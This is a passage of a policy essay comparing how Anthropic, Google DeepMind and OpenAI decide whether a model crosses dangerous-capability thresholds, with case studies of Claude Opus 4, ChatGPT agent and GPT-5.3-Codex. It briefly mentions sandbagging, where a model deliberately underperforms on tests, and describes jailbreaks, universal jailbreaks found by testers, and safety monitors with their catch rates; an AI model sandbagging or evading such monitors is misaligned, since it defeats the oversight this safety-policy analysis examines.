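Anthropic set two thresholds. A model reached the first if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reached the second if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI development. The old autonomy test, with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing but no longer trigger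 stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not need them. As a margin of safety, Anthropic assumed that a model was below the AI research threshold only if it could not do a wide range of these tasks.

Testing had two stages. Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. If not, no further testing was necessary. If so, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. This took four things:

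1. **Threats.** Anthropic had to make "a compelling case" that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model, and that no threat it had left untested carried a substantial amount of risk.
2. **Evaluations.** Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results, and check that a failure came from the model and not from a badly designed test.
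3. **Elicitation.** Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's had to try to get useful help from the model and fail. They had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its restrictions, and so had to test versions without safety training.
4. **Forecasting.** Anthropic had to estimate informally how much further training and better techniques would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

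These requirements cover nearly everything in the inability argument. The minimum standard for elicitation is probably the weakest point, since it called for only basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Clymer and colleagues wanted the developer to train the model directly on stand-ins for the dangerous task, which is a more demanding test of hidden ability.

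Staff then put the evidence into a Capability Report. To keep a model under the lighter safeguards, they had to make an affirmative case in the report that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", and a list of scores was not enough. In 2023 a model had stayed under those safeguards because no test had raised an alarm.

### The default rule

Under version 2.0, if Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing", it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, has the same rule. In a footnote to both versions, Anthropic adds that for a substantial period, models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold, but it might still be "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction" and so choose to add the safeguards.

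This is a rule-out standard. None of the three companies had previously written one into a framework to decide whether a model is over a threshold. The standard is almost as clear in the glossary as in the rule itself, where the ASL-3 safeguards are for a model that "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". Inconclusive evidence now led to restriction, so the developer of the model with fifty failures would have had to explain why fifty were enough to show that it was below the threshold.

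Anthropic could still deploy a model that it had failed to clear, provided it applied the ASL-3 safeguards and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need ASL-4. That consequence was bearable, which may be why a company could accept it. The follow-up assessment used the same procedure, so Anthropic again had to show that the model was sufficiently far from the next set of thresholds. If it could not show this, and also could not show that the original safeguards were appropriate, the policy gave it no grounds to deploy the model.

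Anthropic also committed to making a second affirmative case, that its safeguards met the standard. If it couldn't, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". If the safeguards were not ready, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that wasn't possible either, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it thought this "should rarely be necessary".

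For the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic replaced many specific requirements with descriptions of the results it wanted. In 2023 it had required many dozens of hours of expert attacks in each subject. Now it had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It no longer fixed the hours or the pass mark in advance, reasoning that the right pass mark depended on other defenses, including how quickly it could detect and repair a breach.

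### What Anthropic removed, and why

The same revision took away most of the numbers that an outsider could have used to check the case.

The largest loss was tests fixed in advance. Anthropic argued that such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious for the real danger. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve each set beforehand was impractical. These are good reasons, and the 2023 tests were partly placeholders. But five months earlier, Anthropic had defended setting alarm scores in advance as a guard against commercial pressure. An affirmative case gives no such protection, because the people who write it can choose which tests to emphasize after they know the scores.

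*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical comment on the change, calls the new policy "almost maximally flexible" and says that this "seems strictly worse". "Strictly" is too strong, because the old policy was more definite about tests but had no default rule. Without one, a company can run excellent tests and still release a model when nobody understands the results.

Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams concentrate on frequent testing rather than on more thorough tests and better methods. And it dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule that set the computing power for elicitation at 1% of the model's, because specific methods can become outdated and the science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be.

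Each change makes sense by itself, but they work against each other. In the worst case, a model goes without a new test through almost a fourfold increase in effective compute and almost a full interval of fine-tuning. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year, or a factor of about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. With the old three-month interval, total growth between tests could approach a factor of about 5.3 (4 × 1.3), which fits inside a sixfold buffer, but with the new six-month interval it could approach about 6.9 (4 × 1.7). The longer interval therefore needed a larger buffer, but Anthropic stopped promising any particular size at the same time.

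The forecasts were supposed to fill the gap. If "sufficiently far" has to cover everything that might happen before the next test, it should mean roughly a factor of seven on these figures, but Anthropic never gave a number. In another footnote, Anthropic lets its Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit lower than the usual fourfold increase for a model that is "just barely below" a threshold, until the stronger safeguards are in place. It's hard to see how such a model could also be "sufficiently far" from the threshold.

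### Who judged the case

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. From October 2024, the officer was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. Before release, Anthropic had to share the decision and the report with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on changes to the policy, but it did not need approval from either. It would ask internal and outside experts for comments, generally to improve its future methods, though on high-stakes questions the two decision-makers would "likely" ask before deciding. Anthropic also promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would not cover whether its conclusions were right.

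The strongest point in the critical comment is that a chief executive has a very large incentive to release a model, because holding back might endanger the company. That was also true under version 1.0, and version 2.0 at least narrowed the question, because the two officers had to accept or reject a written argument, and rejecting it had a known consequence. But Buhl and colleagues consider a capable review body, internal or external, essential to a safety case. Anthropic's policy let only the two officers reject a case and gave nobody the job of arguing that a model was dangerous. An inadequate case could have passed, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing because they had no fixed scores or buffer to compare it with. They could see how strictly the company would apply the rule to itself only when it first did so, in May 2025.

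By then Anthropic had revised the policy twice more without changing the default rule. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold into two levels, the lower of which required a separate affirmative case about misaligned goals. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2, from May, narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security measures had to stop.

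Version 2.2 also includes an exception for competition. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic would then have to show that its model added little to the existing danger, instead of showing that the model was safe enough.

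## Early 2025: safety cases at Google DeepMind and a new OpenAI framework

Google DeepMind rewrote its framework on 4 February 2025, and OpenAI followed on 15 April. Both companies now wanted a written case that their safeguards were good enough before they released a dangerous model. Anthropic had adopted the same idea the previous October, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its new reports parallel Anthropic's. But neither company copied Anthropic's default rule, under which a model counts as over a threshold unless its developer can show that it is under.

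### A safety case, once the model has reached the level

Google DeepMind's first framework called for a safety case at one step of its deployment scale but assigned no dangerous ability to that step. Version 2.0 extended the requirement to every Critical Capability Level for misuse, of which there were now five, covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The company first develops safeguards and a safety case, "an assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. General release then "takes place only after the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the case adequate for each level that the model has reached. Google DeepMind explained in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it made the change because all critical capabilities warrant this treatment.

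For a model that has reached a level, this is a rule-out standard, since an unconvincing case blocks general availability. But a footnote limits "general availability" to public products without significant restrictions on who may use them or how, so a preview for selected customers needs no approved case, and neither does use inside Google. Google DeepMind also doesn't say which body is the appropriate one. Three internal councils may approve its plans after a warning (its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council), and presumably one of them would judge the safety case too.

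The bigger limit is that only a model that "has reached" a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case. On each of its early-warning tests, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold, a score which suggests that the model may reach the level before the next round of tests. An alert does not trigger a safety case, but staff then assess how close the model is to the level, analyze the risk and draw up a response plan. If they decide that the model is still far from the level, the plan may consist of more testing.

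Release therefore has two stages. Google DeepMind first looks for evidence that the model has the ability, and if it finds none, the framework requires nothing more before release. If the model does have the ability, the company must then argue that it is safe enough. The burden of proof shifts from showing that the model has the ability to showing that it is safe enough, but the company does not say who decides that a model has reached a level, how sure they must be, or what happens if they can't tell.

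Version 2.0 also dropped the first framework's sixfold buffer and sixfold testing interval, which together had left no margin in the worst case. It replaced them with tests done "regularly" and a safety buffer of unstated size, so outsiders can no longer work out whether there is a margin.

If existing protections look inadequate for a model that has set off an alert, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The release rule still blocks general release of a model that has reached a capability level, but pausing training is optional. Google DeepMind recommends its security levels to the whole industry, and says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

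Google DeepMind gives reasons for keeping its commitments flexible. It calls security a collective-action problem, because guarding one company's weights achieves little if a thief can take equally capable ones from a competitor. It wants protections to be proportionate to the risk, so that they do not needlessly restrict access and innovation. It also says that it chose its capability levels conservatively, and that it is unclear how far they translate into real harm. If that is right, a model that slightly exceeds a level unnoticed may not be dangerous yet. This is a fair defense of the first stage, but it depends on how far the levels are below the point of real danger, which Google DeepMind does not estimate.

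### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

"Until now, our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release, OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). But it expected soon to have models that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would then have to rely on safeguards to make its models safe.

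OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium scores and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one.

| Category | High: the model can | What High requires | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help to create a known threat | Security; misuse safeguards before outside release | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without human help |
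| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Security; misuse safeguards before outside release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Security | Fully automate AI research |

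At the Critical level, OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards even during development. It had not yet specified these safeguards, so its guideline for all three categories was to halt further development until it did.

The company chose these categories using five criteria. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this approach defends only against dangers that someone can spell out in advance. Requiring a risk to be measurable also affects the burden of proof, because a danger that nobody can yet measure has no threshold for a model to cross.

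OpenAI can confirm one definition of Critical only in hindsight. A model counts as fully automating research if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives about four weeks per generation as an example of that pace. As thezvi points out, the company could be some three generations further on before it had the evidence. OpenAI calls the faster pace a lagging indicator and the superhuman scientist the leading one, so early warning depends on recognizing such a scientist in time.

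### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed

The framework covers any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that an earlier safeguards report does not address. That is a low bar for testing, but someone has to decide whether a release meets it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

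Every covered model goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score indicating that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can find that the model has reached High or Critical capability and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not reached either level and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study with human participants.

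This is a rule-in standard with some room for discretion. A model that fails a weapons task fifty times will score below any sensible indicative threshold. The group may then end its review, or it could ask how well the testers drew out the model's abilities, but nobody has to make the case that the model is below High.

OpenAI does recognize that a negative result is weak evidence. It regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to take this uncertainty into account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published the same day as the framework, argues that the purpose of such tests is to establish an upper bound. A company can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better methods. OpenAI mentions no such buffer, and the commentary finds that the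 new framework contains less about forecasting than the 2023 version.

The new framework may also produce weaker tests. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It now promises to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to publish the weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized this change. He was glad to see the framework updated but wrote on X that OpenAI was quietly reducing its safety commitments, Goldman and Kahn report. OpenAI reasons that testers should have the means a real attacker would have, and a customer without access to the weights has less freedom to retrain the model, which makes sense as long as nobody steals the weights.

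OpenAI's framework has no rule for what happens to a release when the evidence is inconclusive. The closest provision covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, one possible response is to use a "conservative upper bound" on the model's true score. This resembles a precautionary designation, but it is optional and covers only one cause of doubt. OpenAI will also begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, but beginning this work does not delay the release. The wording is firmest for the Critical level, where a forecast that a model will reach it is enough to require safeguards during development.

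### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Once the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model is High, the burden of proof moves to OpenAI. The company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it deploys the model. Staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that the protections work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations in the information. The group recommends release if it is confident that the protections are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release.

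OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than medium risk, but that limit applied to the score after mitigation, so filters could already bring a High model within it. Goldman and Kahn describe the change as a retreat, but, as thezvi says, the basic approach is the same. OpenAI did change how it judges the filters. It used to rerun the ability tests with the filters on, a method it now calls flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees, because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals. A low score with the filters on could therefore mean only that the testers had not tried jailbreaks.

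Under the new method, OpenAI examines each safeguard separately. To protect against misuse, it can claim that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It must cover every "plausible known" route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and sets a passing mark. The evidence might include how much effort red teams need to break through, or how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

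OpenAI does not say how effective safeguards must be. To "minimize" a risk is to reduce it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" removes that requirement without substituting a number or level of confidence. Suppose a red team fails fifty times to get past a model's refusals and fifty times to evade its monitors. Each record is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%. If the two defenses fail independently, an attack could beat both roughly 0.3% of the time (0.058²). If the same trick beats both, the figure is still 5.8%. The framework's wording would allow one reviewer to call either result sufficient and another to call both inadequate.

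*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* therefore calls the High standard "super vague". It argues that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability, so stating it tells a reader almost nothing. It also finds the thresholds unclear, because OpenAI does not say whether a High model must help one novice in ten thousand to make a weapon, or all of them. Three months earlier, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) had collected similar complaints about the first frameworks of all three companies. One was that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's 2023 phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" meant, whereas British government guidance called for thresholds on which observers with the same information would agree. OpenAI's new framework used a similar phrase, "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

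OpenAI presented the revision differently, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. The company had reasons not to write a fixed checklist. Many of the techniques still needed research, the right protections differ from one release to another, and better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. These are good reasons for not fixing the methods, but they don't explain why OpenAI could not state how much risk it would accept, which need not change with every new filter. Without that figure, a model can fail the standard only if the people applying it are willing to fail it.

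### Who can overrule the advisory group

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the chief executive. The chief executive or a designee appoints them and their chair, funds their work, and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Employees can, with some limits, ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an executive who overruled the group could not easily hide it from the staff.

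Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, went through the document clause by clause and classified its provisions by strength, from "allows" through "requests" to "demands". They found that it requests tests and safeguards but demands none. One of their reasons is that the framework is only a PDF file, but that would be equally true of any voluntary policy, however strict. Their stronger evidence is the list of powers that the chief executive holds over the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI writes that High systems "must have" sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive, who has the most to gain from a release, decides whether they do.

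### If a rival releases first

OpenAI also set out when it might lower its requirements. Another developer might build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" this, it might reduce the safeguards it requires in that area on these conditions:

- It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
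- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI normally has to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from its own model. Under this clause it still bears the burden of proof, but it has to show instead that its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a world that already contains the rival's model, is small. The best argument for the change is that an attacker who can already use an unprotected model gains little from a second one, but this holds only if the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's.

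The word "meaningfully" also makes the condition easier to satisfy as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1 in 1,000, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 1 in 1,000, doubling the risk. If a rival has already raised the chance to 10 in 1,000, the same addition increases it by only a tenth. OpenAI would be responsible for the same number of expected deaths in both cases, and the framework does not specify whether to judge the addition by its size or by its share of the total.

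Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, read the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". The third condition is OpenAI's answer to the worry about a race to the bottom. It prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but still allows it to be only slightly more careful.

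Other critics of the framework liked the clause. thezvi thought that public acknowledgment would create good incentives, since OpenAI would have to point out that another company was acting irresponsibly. He wanted OpenAI to name that company and let a trusted third party compare the safeguards, because "it's easy to use this as an excuse when it doesn't apply". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep its safeguards ahead of a rival's, but says that a promise to say so in public is better than none.

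OpenAI may never need the clause, because if it can call almost any set of safeguards sufficient, it has no reason to announce that it is lowering its standard. The Safety Advisory Group also already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies, whenever it judges safeguards. OpenAI has no duty to tell the public about that judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without any of the three conditions applying. Google DeepMind attached no conditions to its own warning that it might not follow its protocols if others did not.

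### Confidence in detection

Both frameworks require more of a company after it finds a dangerous ability than before. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize the assumption that the company will find the ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to be catastrophic, published the essay in a series whose essays represent only their named authors' views. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework but the 2023 version of OpenAI's, so their criticism of OpenAI applies only where the new version keeps the old approach.

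They put back words that the companies left out. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for each level the model has reached, and they insert "we believe" before "the model has reached". The added words show that the requirement can fail in two ways. A dangerous model may never set off the alert, or it may set off the alert and staff may wrongly conclude that it falls short of the level or that ordinary protections will do. The authors find that none of the five frameworks they reviewed adequately allows for false negatives.

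Suppose 20 of a company's 100 new models have reached a threshold, but its tests miss five of them. The company writes safety cases for the other 15 and releases the five without one. Stricter reviewers would make no difference to those five because they never see them. To catch such models, the company would have to improve its tests or require some proof of safety even for models that test below the threshold.

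Collman and colleagues also doubt that a list of thresholds can be complete. Abilities tend to rise together, so a model that has crossed a threshold on the list may have crossed another that nobody thought of. They want each company to publish its estimate of how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, how reliable its safeguards are, and how much remaining risk it will accept, as mature industries do. They argue that even a rough guess is useful if nobody knows the real numbers, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2% chance. A company could guess low, but outsiders could check a published miss rate against later cases where users got more out of a model than its testers had.

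OpenAI's new framework partly addresses the essay's criticism by describing test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. But it makes only a general promise to consider uncertainty. The essay's main objection still applies, because the framework does not require an argument that a model is safe if the model passes the tests.

### The four questions

| | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
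|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what about the threshold? | After an alert, staff must find that the model has reached a level | The Safety Advisory Group must find that the model has reached High or Critical |
| What is the default rule? | None; further assessment is possible | None for releases; deeper tests are possible |
| What must the company show about safeguards? | A safety case that an internal body finds adequate, for general release only | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
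| Is it a duty, and who decides? | A duty for general release, an option for a pause; internal bodies decide | A duty in its wording; the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse it |

The answers to the first and third questions conflict. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to build safeguards, test them and defend them in writing, and it may have to delay a product. If it finds none, it avoids all of this. Stricter safeguard requirements therefore give a company more reason to leave it unresolved whether a model is dangerous, and at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same leadership controls the testing budget and the release date. Anthropic's default rule removed much of this incentive by requiring the stronger safeguards in cases of doubt. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could add safeguards when in doubt, but neither had promised to.

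## May 2025 to early 2026: safeguards for models that could not be cleared

Anthropic first applied its default rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. Over the next nine months, OpenAI and Google also had models at or near a threshold, but their frameworks had no rule for cases of doubt.

### What Anthropic could not rule out

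Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training obtain or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and it concentrated on biology. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better on important tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved unlike any model they had tested before.

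In the test closest to the threshold, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calculated a model's "uplift" by dividing the average score of the group that used it by the control group's average.

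| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic declined to clear the model because the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

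That was a sensible decision with groups this small. Anthropic does not define its plus-or-minus figures. If they are standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for groups of nine puts the uplift between 1.8 and 3.6 for Opus 4 and between 1.2 and 2.5 for Sonnet 4, so only Opus 4 could plausibly be over the threshold. If they are already 95% intervals, the upper ends rise to about 4.4 and 3.0, so Sonnet 4 could also be over it.

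The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous by Anthropic's measure. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have meant an uplift of only 4, which was below Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it could not be reached either, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. Anthropic describes human trials as the typical way to show that a model has a capability, but this trial could only show that Opus 4 lacked it or leave the question open.

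The other results were mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 0.83, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as showing that a model had the capability. On the second it scored 0.72, in the range that called for more evaluation. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the threshold for concern of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also saw it make errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the trial, every participant's plan contained a critical failure.

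Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from such tests, and whether companies' evaluations measure an amateur's chances of building a bioweapon at all. Anthropic concedes that a written plan leaves out laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence, and is unsure how uplift on paper translates into real-world uplift. Still, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

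### From doubt to restriction

Under a rule-in standard, a company could have defended either decision with these results. Anthropic's default rule was more definite, because any model the company could not clear counted as over the threshold. Jared Kaplan, who was responsible for the policy, acknowledged in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk. He explained the decision by saying, "we're not sure if we can rule out the risk".

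It is harder to tell how much the rule affected Anthropic's decision, because the company had already chosen to do what the rule required before it applied. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet found this necessary, so that it could practice before it had to. Its announcement cited the requirement but also called the decision voluntary, noting that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", and both descriptions are accurate.

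Sonnet 4 shows how much judgment the rule leaves. Anthropic released it under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, although it scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, within the range where the rule required more evaluation. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in threshold, but a model had to score below the lower, rule-out threshold to be cleared by the test. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. However, Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as helpful as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less helpful than Opus 4. This is a reasonable case for clearing Sonnet 4, but it rests on an overall impression. A company keen to avoid the stronger safeguards could have made a similar case for Opus 4, whose uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold.

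Under ASL-3, people could still use Opus 4 for nearly everything. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller language models that scan each prompt and response and block a narrow range of dangerous information. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted organizations. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorize access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

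The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It judged that biological weapons carried the largest consequences, which is a good reason to start with them. Even so, Anthropic arguably provided no evidence of its own about chemical weapons, and its default rule has no exception for risks it did not test.

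### OpenAI and "definitive evidence"

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and do research for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for the release, said that OpenAI would treat the system as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, its definition of High, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

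One of its employees, quoted by Fortune (2025), was also not sure that the model had this ability, but thought it "would have been deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

OpenAI's evidence was weaker than Anthropic's on the point that mattered, whether the model could help novices. With its refusals removed, the agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It got the best score yet on correcting laboratory protocols, but still fell below the median expert's 42%. It stood out at finding information. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent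 answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried the agent expected it to help graduate students and other trained researchers most, and warned that its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of increases that each look minor can together take a model over that threshold. Under any rule-in standard, testers who compare each model only with the last one can miss this cumulative increase.

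### Required or chosen?

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not require the company to treat a model as High when it had not determined whether the model was High. The framework's duties apply to systems that reach High. The steps it lists for the Safety Advisory Group do not include this precaution, though they are only examples.

The framework also does not require definitive evidence. The group may consider everything it knows, so it could have found that the agent had probably crossed the threshold, which would have made the same safeguards mandatory. By calling the step a precaution, OpenAI avoided that finding and left itself free to decide differently about the next doubtful model. Still, it made the same decision in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology in almost the same words, and again for later models in the series.

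Because OpenAI treated the agent as High, it had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It trained the agent to refuse to give any help with weapons, and ran two monitors on every conversation, the first to detect biology and the second to judge whether the content was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the content it should have flagged. OpenAI also banned users who sought dangerous help.

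Britain's AI Security Institute tested early versions and found seven universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the protections on many different requests. OpenAI fixed all seven before release but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further tests.

OpenAI also tested the protected agent with novices. Contractors with science backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making a dangerous toxin or pathogen, one with ordinary search tools and the other with ChatGPT agent. On abrin, a plant poison, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without ChatGPT agent and 36.9% with it.

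OpenAI tested whether the gain exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values this close to 1 are more informative than most failures to detect an effect, because testing whether the gain was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. This is fairly good evidence against a large gain in the quizzes, but not against a moderate one.

It was less clear whether OpenAI had met its own security requirements. A model treated as High in biology must have security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, criticizes OpenAI for never claiming to have met that standard. The card describes access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, but does not relate them to the standard. An outsider could see that OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as High, but not whether it had met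 all the requirements for a High model.

### The first High model in cybersecurity

OpenAI did not at first treat its models as High in cybersecurity. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and then GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in this area but short of High. On 5 February 2026 it released another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again begins "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but it gives a new reason for the precaution, which is almost word for word Anthropic's test for Opus 4: "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reaches the threshold.

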